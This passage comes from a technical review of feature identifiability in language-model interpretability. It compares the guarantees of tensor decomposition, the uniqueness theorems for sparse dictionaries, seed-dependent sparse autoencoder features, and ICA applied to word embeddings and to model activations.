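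Sivan also shows that one can check the Lovitz–Petrov condition in polynomial time after finding a decomposition, even though the number of groups is exponential. For each pair of features, a standard optimisation method finds the group containing both that comes closest to violating the condition. With 6,143 features there are 18.9 million pairs, so even this check would take a lot of computing time. Passing it would also be weak evidence when the tensor comes from data, because random errors almost always remove exact linear dependencies, so estimated directions could pass even if the true ones fail. A useful certificate for data would have to measure how far the directions are from linear dependence, as the robust theorem does.

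### How many features can efficient algorithms find?

Other algorithms go beyond Kruskal's limit by assuming more about the directions or by using higher-order tensors. The table lists what polynomial-time methods can provably handle.

| Order | Condition on the directions | Number of features | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Linearly independent | d | 768 | 4,096 |
| 3 | Kruskal's condition | 3d/2 − 1 | 1,151 | 6,143 |
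| 3 | Generic, with three separate dictionaries | just under 2d | under 1,536 | under 8,192 |
| 3 | Random | about d^1.5 | about 21,000 | about 262,000 |
| 4 | Slightly perturbed at random | d²/10 | 58,982 | 1,677,721 |
| 5 | Slightly perturbed at random | d²/2 | 294,912 | 8,388,608 |

Simultaneous diagonalisation can be used when the directions are linearly independent. Vijayaraghavan bounds the error it can tolerate, and this bound shrinks as the directions get closer to being dependent or as the ratios between the two diagonalised matrices' corresponding entries get closer to each other.

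The limit near 2d is due to Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*. Before their work, the best efficient decomposition for generic third-order tensors reached 4d/3. Their method uses larger relatives of the matrix Ω. For a chosen whole number p, it turns the tensor into a square matrix with (2p + 1)!/(p!(p + 1)!) × d rows, to which each term of the decomposition contributes a rank of (2p)!/(p!p!). Dividing the number of rows by this rank gives the largest number of terms that can fit without overlapping:

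(2 − 1/(p + 1))d.

With p = 1 this is 3d/2, and it approaches 2d as p grows, but the matrix grows much faster than the number of features. Reaching 1.9d requires p = 9, and at d = 4,096 the matrix has 378 million rows. The running time is polynomial in d for any fixed fraction of 2d, but the last few percent take a great deal of computation.

The theorem of Kothari and colleagues also assumes that the three factor matrices are generic and chosen separately. In a cumulant tensor all three are the same dictionary, so the theorem does not automatically apply. Averages of x⊗y⊗z from three separately trained models fit the assumption better, because each model has its own dictionary. Kothari and colleagues left the effect of noise for future work.

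Methods of this kind cannot handle much higher ranks. Lovitz (2026) proves in *Explicit tensors beyond the linear flattening barrier* that comparing matrix ranks in this way cannot establish a rank above 2d − 1 for a d × d × d tensor, whichever linear rearrangement into a matrix is used. Kothari and colleagues found that a large class of nonlinear rearrangements is also limited to ranks of at most a constant times d. These results leave open whether a different kind of algorithm could do better.

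Random directions are easier because they are nearly perpendicular. When we multiply the tensor by the same unit vector along all three indices, the result is largest near the feature directions. Ma and colleagues use this in an algorithm that searches for plausible higher moments consistent with the third, then applies simultaneous diagonalisation to them. It handles up to about d^1.5 features, apart from logarithmic factors, if all the terms have equal weight. Features that differ in frequency by a factor of a thousand would not meet the equal-weight condition. Kothari and colleagues cite evidence that d^1.5 is close to the limit for any efficient algorithm, even on random directions. At d = 4,096, d^1.5 is about 262,000, less than a tenth of the 2.8 million features for which a generic third-order decomposition is unique.

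At order four, we can rearrange the tensor into a d² × d² matrix that is the sum of the terms κⱼ(aⱼ⊗aⱼ)(aⱼ⊗aⱼ)ᵀ. If the vectors aⱼ⊗aⱼ are linearly independent, they span its column space. An ordinary eigenvalue calculation finds this space but, because of the rotation problem, not the individual vectors. To find those, the algorithm uses the fact that each aⱼ⊗aⱼ is also a d × d matrix of rank one, while most mixtures of them are not. It searches the space for rank-one matrices, which correspond exactly to the features if the directions are in sufficiently general position.

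Ma and colleagues proved that a version of this method tolerates errors when the number of features is at most d²/10. Their proof allows any feature directions, but then adds a small random perturbation to each. The tolerable error depends polynomially on the size of the perturbation. With order-five tensors, grouping two pairs of indices and using simultaneous diagonalisation allows up to d²/2 features under similar assumptions. These results cover dictionaries that would be exactly degenerate without the perturbation, but training isn't guaranteed to perturb a network's features in this way, so features arranged in a nearly regular pentagon could still require a very accurate tensor.

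An SAE with 32 features per dimension has 131,072 features at d = 4,096. That is 16 times the best generic limit at order three, half the approximate limit for random directions, and about 8% of the limit at order four. A dictionary of 34 million features, the size of the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, would fall under the order-four limit only if the activations had more than 18,000 dimensions. The fourth cumulant can therefore handle far more features than the third. The fifth raises the limit another fivefold, but it is a much larger tensor and needs more data.

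### Storing the tensor, or avoiding it

Even the fourth cumulant is very large. The table gives the total number of entries and the space needed to store only the distinct ones, at four bytes each.

| Order | Entries, d = 768 | Storage | Entries, d = 4,096 | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 × 10⁸ | 0.3 GB | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 46 GB |
| 4 | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 58 GB | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 47 TB |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 9 TB | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 39 PB |

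A large server can hold the fourth cumulant at d = 768, but recovering the features from it is harder. With 24,576 features, a basis for the space of the aⱼ⊗aⱼ takes about 29 GB. The standard method for finding the rank-one matrices in that space then solves linear equations with one unknown for each pair of features, or about 300 million in total. At d = 4,096 with 131,072 features, the basis alone would take 4.4 TB.

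Many methods need only the result of multiplying the tensor by vectors, which we can compute directly from the activations. For centred activations with covariance C, multiplying the fourth cumulant by u along three indices gives

average of (u·x)³x − 3(uᵀCu)Cu.

This takes two passes through the coordinates of each activation, or about 8 billion multiplications for a million tokens at d = 4,096. FastICA uses the same formula after whitening, which makes C the identity. Calculating the estimate without storing the tensor gives exactly the same result, so it saves memory but does not reduce sampling error.

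Sivan's algorithm suits this approach well. The matrix T(u) is the average of (u·x)xxᵀ, so one pass over the data gives T(u), T(v) and T(w). A second pass gives the three matrices for Ω′. At d = 4,096, the two large matrices have 151 million entries each, and the algorithm doesn't need to store the 11 billion distinct entries of the third cumulant.

We can also fit a whole dictionary without forming the tensor. Let b₁, …, bₙ be candidate directions with weights w₁, …, wₙ, and let K be the estimated fourth cumulant. The squared error of the fit is

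|K|² − 2 × (sum over j of wⱼ K(bⱼ)) + (sum over i and j of wᵢwⱼ(bᵢ·bⱼ)⁴),

where K(b) = average of (b·x)⁴ − 3(bᵀCb)² is the fourth cumulant along b. The first term doesn't depend on the candidates, so we can ignore it. The others need only products between pairs of vectors, because the inner product of two rank-one tensors of order four is the fourth power of the inner product of their vectors. Gradient descent can then adjust the directions and weights using batches of activations, much as it trains an SAE.

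This makes large problems feasible but loses the guarantees. The error has many local minima, and gradient descent may stop at a dictionary that fits worse than the true one. Restarting from different random directions is a partial check. If two runs reach equally small errors with different dictionaries, either the decomposition isn't unique or the data are too noisy to distinguish them. Even if all runs agree, they may have found the same wrong minimum.

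Another compromise is to first project the activations randomly onto 256 dimensions. The distinct entries of the fourth cumulant then take up 0.7 GB, but the limit of d²/10 falls to about 6,500 features. Every feature of the original layer still contributes to the projected activations, so the method can work only if the layer has no more features than this limit, or if those beyond it add so little to the fourth cumulant that the algorithm can treat them as noise.

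## Do sparse autoencoders have a uniqueness guarantee of their own?

Tensor methods identify a unique dictionary by assuming something about how the sources depend on one another. SAEs rely on sparsity instead. Sparsity can also determine a unique dictionary, even when the sources are strongly dependent and the features far outnumber the dimensions. But the theorems that show this assume an ideal search over all possible dictionaries, which SAE training doesn't perform, and more data than anyone could collect. In practice, two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features.

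### How sparsity can determine a dictionary

Suppose that at most k of the n features are active on each input, and that x = As holds without noise. Another dictionary with n directions might also explain every activation with at most k active features. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the two must be the same, apart from order and scale, under two conditions:

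- *The spark condition.* Two different lists of sources, each with at most k nonzero entries, never give the same activation. If n is at least 2k, this means that every 2k feature directions are linearly independent, so the Kruskal rank of A is at least 2k.
- *Enough examples.* The data include every combination of k features. If the strengths are random, k + 1 activations per combination are enough.

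The proof is short when k = 1. Every activation lies on the line of one feature, so one example per feature is enough to determine all n lines. Any dictionary of n directions that also fits these examples with one feature each must have exactly one direction on each line, so it is the original dictionary.

For larger k, activations that use the same k features fill a k-dimensional subspace. A rival dictionary has a limited number of combinations of k features, so with enough examples, k independent activations from this subspace must use the same rival combination. That combination's k directions then span the same subspace. Hillar and Sommer prove that if the subspaces match for every combination, the directions match too. For example, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 only in the line of feature 1, so the two planes together determine that feature's direction.

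These conditions don't require independent sources or limit the number of features. Almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition if d is at least 2k, so in 4,096 dimensions, up to 2,048 features could be active at once, whether the dictionary has ten thousand features or 34 million.

The difficulty is the amount of data. With 131,072 features and k = 2 active at a time, k + 1 examples of each combination come to 26 billion activations. With k = 50, they come to about 10¹⁹³. This many examples are enough to guarantee uniqueness, and fewer might be, but no realistic dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of the combinations.

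The spark condition is also NP-hard to check. A simple sufficient test again uses the largest absolute cosine μ. If (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, any 2k directions are linearly independent. Even at the smallest μ possible for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this test can confirm the condition only for up to 32 active features.

A limit on how many features can be active at once can also be too loose to be informative. Any three directions that surround the origin of a plane can rebuild every point in it from at most two non-negative sources. So if two of the three colours may be active at once, sparsity doesn't help determine where the colour directions lie.

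### Features must sometimes occur apart

The uniqueness theorem in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) can hold even when the data lack some combinations of features. It assumes that, for each feature, the combinations containing it have no other feature in common, and that every feature belongs to the same number of combinations.

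For example, suppose nine features form a 3 × 3 grid and each activation uses the three features of one row or one column, which makes the features strongly dependent. For a typical dictionary in six dimensions, the features in each row and each column span a three-dimensional subspace, and a row's subspace meets a column's only along the direction of the feature they share. The six subspaces therefore determine all nine directions. The theorem guarantees recovery from 169 suitably varied activations for each row and each column, or 1,014 in total. By contrast, a generic third-order tensor with nine features in six dimensions has two decompositions.

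Garfinkle and Hillar also allow noise. If the error in each activation is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. We also don't need to know the exact number of features. In the grid example, given enough data, a dictionary of eleven directions that fits the data must include at least seven of the nine features.

The condition fails for the animal–dog pair, because every combination that contains "dog" also contains "animal". *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) gives a starker example, in which two features are always active together and their strengths are independent Gaussians. As with the circular feature, the data then determine only the plane containing the two features, not their individual directions. Sparsity tolerates much more dependence than ICA does, but it doesn't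 solve the problem of nested features.

### Treating dependence as noise in a tensor

Barak and colleagues also found a way to combine sparsity with tensor decomposition. For a unit vector u and an even order m, consider the average of (u·x)ᵐ over the activations. If only one feature is active at a time, and each source is scaled so that the average of sⱼᵐ is 1, this average equals

(a₁·u)ᵐ + … + (aₙ·u)ᵐ.

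Instead of choosing a moment or cumulant that removes the cross terms between features active together, Barak and colleagues bound these terms and treat them as noise. They make two main assumptions about the sources:

- For any two features, the average of sᵢ^(m/2) sⱼ^(m/2) is at most a small number τ.
- The average of a product of m sources is zero whenever some source appears in it an odd number of times.

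If all features are active equally often, with a fixed strength and random signs, τ is the largest fraction of one feature's inputs on which another feature is also active. One feature may therefore make another much more likely, as long as they occur together on only a small fraction of each one's inputs.

The second assumption is more restrictive. As with pairwise mean independence, features may be active together, but the value of one must not predict the sign of another. Subtracting one random activation from another makes each source symmetric around zero, so independent non-negative features then satisfy the assumption. But "animal" and "dog" remain positively correlated after the subtraction, so they violate it.

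Under these assumptions, the average of (u·x)ᵐ exceeds the sum above by at most τσᵐmᵐ. Here σ is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which is at least n/d if the directions have unit length. More data will not reduce this error, because it comes from the dependence between features.

A high order makes the features easier to distinguish from such noise. The sum is at least 1 along every feature direction. If a direction u has a squared cosine of at most 0.9 with every feature, the sum is at most σ × 0.9^((m − 2)/2), where m is the order. For σ = 2, this bound is 1.8 at order 4, 0.78 at order 20 and 0.27 at order 40.

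The algorithm finds one direction at a time:

1. Search for a distribution of unit vectors u on which the average of (u·x)ᵐ is as large as possible. To make the search feasible, accept any list of candidate moments that gives every squared polynomial a non-negative average. This relaxation is the *sum-of-squares* method.
2. Reweight the result with the square of a product of random linear functions. With luck, this favours one feature over all the others.
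3. Take the leading eigenvector of the reweighted second-moment matrix, and repeat to find the remaining features.

Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees required fewer than about √d active features, or 64 at d = 4,096. The new one approximately recovers the directions even when a small constant fraction of the features is active, provided that n is at most a fixed multiple of d. It runs in polynomial time if τ shrinks as a power of d, and in time of order d^(log d) if τ is constant.

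The constants are far too large for the guarantee to apply in practice. At order 20 with σ = 2, σᵐmᵐ is about 10³², so the bound is useful only if τ is below 10⁻³². Barak and colleagues describe the algorithm as efficient only in a theoretical sense.

### From the ideal search to a trained autoencoder

The sparsity theorems establish which dictionaries can fit the data, but they don't give a method for finding one. An SAE differs from the ideal search in several ways. Its penalty usually depends on the strengths of the active features as well as their number. Its encoder estimates the sources with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, although finding the sparsest sources is NP-hard in general. Gradient descent can also stop at a suboptimal dictionary.

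*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the three colour directions to show that the encoder alone can make an SAE return the wrong sources, even when the dictionary is correct. Suppose that red has a strength of 0.7, green 0.5 and blue 0.3, and that the encoder measures the activation along each true direction and sets negative results to zero. It returns 0.3 for red and zero for green and blue, because each colour's measurement includes negative contributions from the other two.

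Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs that use the same matrix for encoding and decoding recover the true features in general only if the features are extremely sparse. By this they mean that the probability of any given feature being active approaches zero, so almost every nonzero activation contains a single feature. They also assume that no two feature directions have a positive cosine similarity. However, SAEs used on language models typically have dozens of active features per token.

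Their claim that the optimum is unique in this limit needs a qualification, because the loss they analyse contains no sparsity penalty. Suppose the true features are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the encoder only sets negative values to zero, these four directions reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. The same four directions rotated by any angle also do this, so the reconstruction error cannot identify the features, however sparse they are. A sparsity penalty on the sources would be lower for the original dictionary, which reconstructs (1, 0) with one source of strength 1, than for the dictionary rotated by 45°, which needs two of strength 0.71.

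Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a uniqueness theorem for less extreme sparsity. It assumes non-negative sources and four further conditions:

- The number of active features per activation stays bounded as the dictionary grows.
- Features have substantial strength, on average, when they are active.
- The cosines between different directions approach zero.
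- No feature accompanies another on more than a small fraction of the other's inputs. This fraction must be well below 1/√n.

The directions are then approximately unique among all dictionaries that satisfy the same conditions. The theorem allows one exception, *feature splitting*, in which several directions in another dictionary combine to give one of the original directions.

The limit on co-occurrence, 1/√n, is only 0.28% for 131,072 features. The earlier pair of features that shared a topic, each active on 20% of that topic's inputs, would exceed this limit by a factor of about 70. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of recovered features fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, which is 6% in that case.

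Chen and colleagues also prove that a particular training procedure finds the features. They simplify the SAE so that its entries learn independently, hold the encoder's offset fixed, and assume that the true directions are random Gaussian vectors. If the features are about equally common and the SAE is wide enough, then with high probability at least one entry aligns with each feature within a bounded number of steps. With three active features of equal strength and entries that fire on 1% of inputs, the bound requires about a million SAE entries per feature. In simulations where the entries did influence one another, a few per feature were enough. Once one entry has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so training pushes the other entries toward it less.

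The analysis also predicts that an entry mainly learns features somewhat rarer than its own firing rate, so the practical version of the algorithm divides the entries into groups with different target rates. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it matched the reconstruction error of *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries, and learned more consistent features than they did across three random starts. But ordinary SAEs with a penalty on total strength were even more consistent in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the entries with the most pronounced activity, either 0.3% (about 200) or 0.05% (about 30) of the 66,000.

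### Training the same autoencoder twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested consistency across whole dictionaries. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. An algorithm then paired features across the two SAEs to maximise their average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45°.

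Even by this lenient standard, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,768 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

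Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. The overlap also depended on the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied feature stability using 96 TopK SAEs trained on the middle of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares their main setting with three alternatives at similar sparsity.

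| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The SAEs with the most stable features explained the least variance. Training the TopK SAE for longer reduced the share of unstable features at first, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

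On average, unstable features were less than half as active as stable ones, and they more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing stable features hurt the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable directions differed between runs but lay in similar subspaces. The leading subspace of one run's unstable directions fitted a second run's unstable directions almost as well as the second run's own leading subspace did. This suggests that different runs produce different axes within roughly the same subspace, as in the rotation problem. The evidence is less precise than it was for the planes in earlier examples, because the unstable directions effectively fill 59% to 65% of the dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance in any set of directions.

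Gerasimov and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a simulation that placed 80 features in general position in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane, with eight features active at a time. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the directions learned for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary violates the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer's sparsity theorem therefore would not guarantee unique directions there, even with a perfect search. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the same mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

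### What seed dependence proves

When two runs give different features, the features depend on more than the activations and the training objective, but the activations may still have a unique sparse dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local minima of the loss, and a loss with many local minima can still have a single best solution. In that case the dictionary would be identifiable, but training would not reliably find it.

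Another possible explanation is that the SAEs are too small. If a network has many more features than the SAE can represent, each run might learn a different selection of real features. This would explain why unmatched features are often interpretable. Larger SAEs should then agree more, but over the sizes that Paulo and Belrose tested, they agreed less.

The optimum itself may also not be unique, or many dictionaries may fit about equally well. A result from Gerasimov and colleagues suggests this. They built SAEs from the features that recurred most often across runs, and when they trained these SAEs further, some of the features drifted towards less reproducible directions. Since training lowers the reconstruction error, those directions probably help reconstruction and are not just places where earlier runs got stuck.

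Comparing the final losses of different runs would help distinguish these explanations, as it does for restarts of a tensor fit. If one run had a clearly lower loss, that would show the others had missed a better solution.

Agreement between runs is also limited evidence, as Harshman argued about factor analysis, because every run could settle on the same wrong dictionary, such as the sparser one in the animal–dog example. Still, checking stability can reveal failures that feature descriptions don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of features was stable, but their automatic descriptions could still score well.

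### Attempts to build an identifiable autoencoder

Pooling several runs can yield more reproducible features. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs from features that recurred across runs, and after brief further training these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. However, this method requires training several SAEs first, and agreement between runs does not show that the selected directions are correct.

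*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reduces ambiguity in the order of the features by training longer and longer initial segments of the feature list to reconstruct the activation. Constraining the order helps with uniqueness only if it also rules out other feature directions, as PCA's ranking by variance does.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) starts from the sparsity theorems. It calls an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same sources, apart from order and sign. The sources need their own condition because, as the paper proves, for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different features.

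The theorem requires that, for the features active in either of two randomly chosen activations, any weighted sum of their directions has about the same length as the vector of weights, which means the directions must be close to perpendicular. This requirement covers only combinations of features that occur in the data, whereas the classical version covers every possible combination. The theorem also requires that any feature can be the only one two activations share, and that the features' strengths vary enough. If two SAEs meet these conditions and reconstruct every activation with a small error, their dictionaries and sources nearly agree, and the difference vanishes as the error goes to zero.

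Nelson and colleagues then made three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another. They allowed negative sources, added a penalty that pushes directions that are active together towards being perpendicular, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its estimate five times. The penalty averages the deviation over selected combinations, so a low value doesn't prove that the condition holds throughout the data.

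On artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the changes together raised the average cosine between matched directions across runs from 0.61 to 0.999 and reduced the reconstruction error from 0.447 to 0.001. Part of this gain is due to the test data, in which sources could take negative values. An ordinary TopK SAE cannot represent such a source with a single direction.

The results were mixed on activations from Pythia-160M, with the same dictionary size and 40 active features. Each row in the table adds one change to the row above. The last column gives the number of features active in both of two runs, as a fraction of those active in either.

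| Version | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between runs | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative sources allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Penalty for overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative sources made both the directions and the active features more consistent but slightly worsened reconstruction. The final version reconstructed the activations best but was less consistent than the ordinary TopK SAE. It showed the same pattern on activations from the image model DINOv2.

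Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining barrier, since the more powerful encoder can clearly represent better solutions. The results are also consistent with Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial ones, not coming from an exactly sparse dictionary, in which case several dictionaries may fit them about equally well. The theorem cannot be used to choose between these explanations, because it guarantees that two SAEs agree only in the limit of zero reconstruction error, and an error of 0.148 is far from that limit.

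## What has been found in real language models?

Researchers have long applied ICA to word embeddings, and in 2026 two researchers applied it to activations throughout three small language models. Most of the resulting components are easy to interpret, and they compare well with principal components and SAE features. There is much less evidence that they are unique. Few studies have checked whether a second fit returns the same components, and no published study appears to have decomposed a third- or fourth-order moment or cumulant tensor of a language model's activations.

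### ICA on word embeddings

Static word embeddings are a simple case because each word has one fixed vector. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) used independent component analysis (ICA) to fit 512 components to 512-dimensional embeddings trained mostly on news text. To measure interpretability, they took the four words with the most extreme values on one side of a component, added an intruder from another component, and asked which word did not belong. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. Human annotators found it in 42% of the tests for ICA components and 31% for the original coordinates. GPT-3.5 found it in 46% for ICA components, 28% for the original coordinates and 27% for principal components.

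ICA and PCA describe the same 512-dimensional space here and differ only in their axes. The gap between their results is therefore evidence that choosing axes by higher-order statistics gives more meaningful ones than choosing them by variance.

Most ICA components were interpretable on only one side of zero. For about 360 of them, the words that depended most on the component had values of mainly one sign. A feature that is usually absent would produce this asymmetry, but a Gaussian source would not, because its distribution is symmetric.

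Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA separately on 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages and used translated words to match the components across languages. Many components, with themes such as ships, plants and meals, had close counterparts in the other languages. Principal components matched much less well. ICA components from the language model BERT also matched those from English word embeddings.

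In a translation test with matched ICA components, the nearest foreign word to an English word was the correct translation 43% of the time in one collection of embeddings and 19% in another. With principal components, the figures were 2% and 1%. A method that learned the mapping from known translations scored 79% and 85%, so ICA recovered only part of the shared structure. Applying a different random rotation and rescaling to each language hardly changed ICA's scores, as expected, because whitening undoes any invertible linear change of coordinates. The agreement between languages is more informative because each set of embeddings came from different text.

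### The components are not independent

ICA makes its components as independent as it can, but some dependence may remain. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured this remaining dependence in 300-dimensional word embeddings. For each pair of whitened components, they computed the average of sᵢ²sⱼ², which is 1 if the two are independent. Subtracting 1 gives κᵢᵢⱼⱼ, a mixed entry of the fourth-order cumulant tensor.

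The average was close to 1 for unrelated pairs, such as a component for dishes and another for scholars and statesmen. It was 1.93 for dishes and beer, 2.12 for organs and mental disorders, and 2.32 for DNA and acids. Words such as "ribose" scored highly on both the DNA and acids components. In 69% of comparisons, GPT-4o mini judged a component's words to be more related to those of its most dependent partner than to those of a weakly dependent one. It gave the opposite answer in 27%.

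The fourth cumulant of these embeddings is therefore not diagonal in the axes ICA found. The sources may be dependent, or there may be more of them than dimensions, in which case each component would be a mixture. ICA may also have missed the best rotation. The "ribose" example suggests dependence is at least part of the explanation, because related meanings occur together in one word.

### Repeated fits on embeddings

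FastICA starts from random directions, so two runs can differ. Musil and Mareček compared two runs and found that a large proportion of the components in one correlated strongly with exactly one component in the other. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) compared ten runs on 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words in each of three languages. They grouped similar components from different runs into 300 clusters. They scored each cluster by the average similarity within it minus the average similarity to components outside it, so a score near 1 meant the runs had found nearly the same component.

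In English, 118 clusters scored above 0.8, compared with 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. Well under half of the 300 components were therefore highly reproducible, although all of them would be unique if the assumptions of Comon's theorem held. Limited data may partly explain this. By the earlier rough estimate, well over d² = 90,000 samples were needed, and each language had 50,000. Li and colleagues also tried BERT, but ICA did not converge, which they attributed mainly to having too little data. Yamagiwa and colleagues had used 100,000 BERT tokens.

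Some of the reproducible components also agreed across languages. A statistical test found 47 matching groups, 26 of which included all three languages.

### Fitting ICA to a language model's activations

According to Barez and colleagues, early studies of language models found that ICA features were no more interpretable than SAE features. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) argues that these comparisons underestimated ICA, partly because standard ICA software often fails to converge on language-model activations.

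Liu and Han studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They collected one million residual stream activations per layer from a varied set of documents. The *residual stream* is the vector that each transformer layer receives, adds to and passes on. By comparison, each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Liu and Han also fitted ICA to each model's table of token embeddings.

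They made three changes to the usual procedure, starting with *row normalisation*, which divides each activation by its length. A few tokens have extremely long activations, which would otherwise have a large influence on the fit. The feature directions survive this step, because x = As becomes

x/|x| = A(s/|x|).

Normalisation divides every source by the length of the activation, which depends on all the sources. Even if the original sources were independent, the rescaled ones are not, so Comon's theorem no longer applies exactly. The effect should be small if many features contribute to the length. If the original sources shared a common scale, normalisation might make them less dependent.

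The second change relaxes the convergence rule. FastICA normally stops once an update moves every direction by less than a threshold, here 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a turn of about 0.8° in the standard software. If the iterations ran out first, Liu and Han still accepted the layer as long as 95% of the directions met the threshold, and marked the others as unstable.

If a layer failed this test too, they halved the number of components and tried again, stopping at 16. Many layers kept as many components as dimensions, but some kept fewer. FastICA usually reduces the number of components by discarding the lowest-variance directions, which may remove rare features.

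The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers converged before any reduction in the number of components.

| Activations | Raw, strict rule | Raw, relaxed rule | Normalised, strict rule | Normalised, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and reduced total iterations by 21.5%.

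Convergence is only weak evidence of a correct answer, however, because the algorithm may have converged on chance features of the sample. With normalisation and the strict rule, it converged for more layers with 1,000 activations than with a million, even though 1,000 points in 768 dimensions are far too few to determine 768 directions. By the earlier estimate of d²/N, a single token in a sample that small could give its own direction an excess kurtosis of about 590.

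Liu and Han also measured non-Gaussianity with log cosh, a common replacement for kurtosis, so their method does not decompose the fourth cumulant. Wei's warning that such functions can produce false features is relevant because it concerns sources whose distributions have two unequal peaks, as those of on/off features do.

### How non-Gaussian are the components?

Liu and Han computed the excess kurtosis of the normalised activations along ICA components, the decoder directions of public SAEs, and 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, the activations were close to Gaussian along random directions, clearly less Gaussian along SAE directions, and least Gaussian along ICA directions.

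ICA's lead is unsurprising because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are not trained to maximize kurtosis. It fits the idea, on which both methods depend, that sparse features stand out from nearly Gaussian mixtures.

The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage. Liu and Han used the directions that measure components for ICA, but for SAEs they used the decoder directions, along which features are added to the activation. When features overlap, the two kinds of direction differ, and projecting onto a decoder direction mixes in other features, which tends to lower the kurtosis. SAE encoder directions would have been a closer match to the ICA directions.

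High kurtosis was associated with simple, local patterns. For each component, Liu and Han found the shortest stretch of text, ending at the current token, that kept the component among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Many needed only the current token. Those that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

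### Can people interpret the components?

Liu and Han sampled 50 converged components at random from each model. Expert annotators read the text that activated each component most strongly, proposed a label, and then wrote new sentences that should and should not activate the component. They labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. The most common type, with 54 components, responded to particular words, and another 33 components responded to short phrases. Others responded to spelling patterns, topics or repetition over long distances.

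One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 16.4 on a sentence about healers being overwhelmed by damage and −0.3 on a similar sentence about a team being overwhelmed by its workload.

A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of sentences. The tests supported 121 labels and partly supported the other 6. Many labels also became more precise. For example, "Scientific research, citation" was narrowed to the full stop after the title in a scientific reference.

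These tests help to rule out components fitted to a single token, which would probably not respond as predicted to new sentences. If a Gemma layer kept all 2,304 dimensions, one token among the million could give its own direction an excess kurtosis of about 5, which is higher than that of several sampled components.

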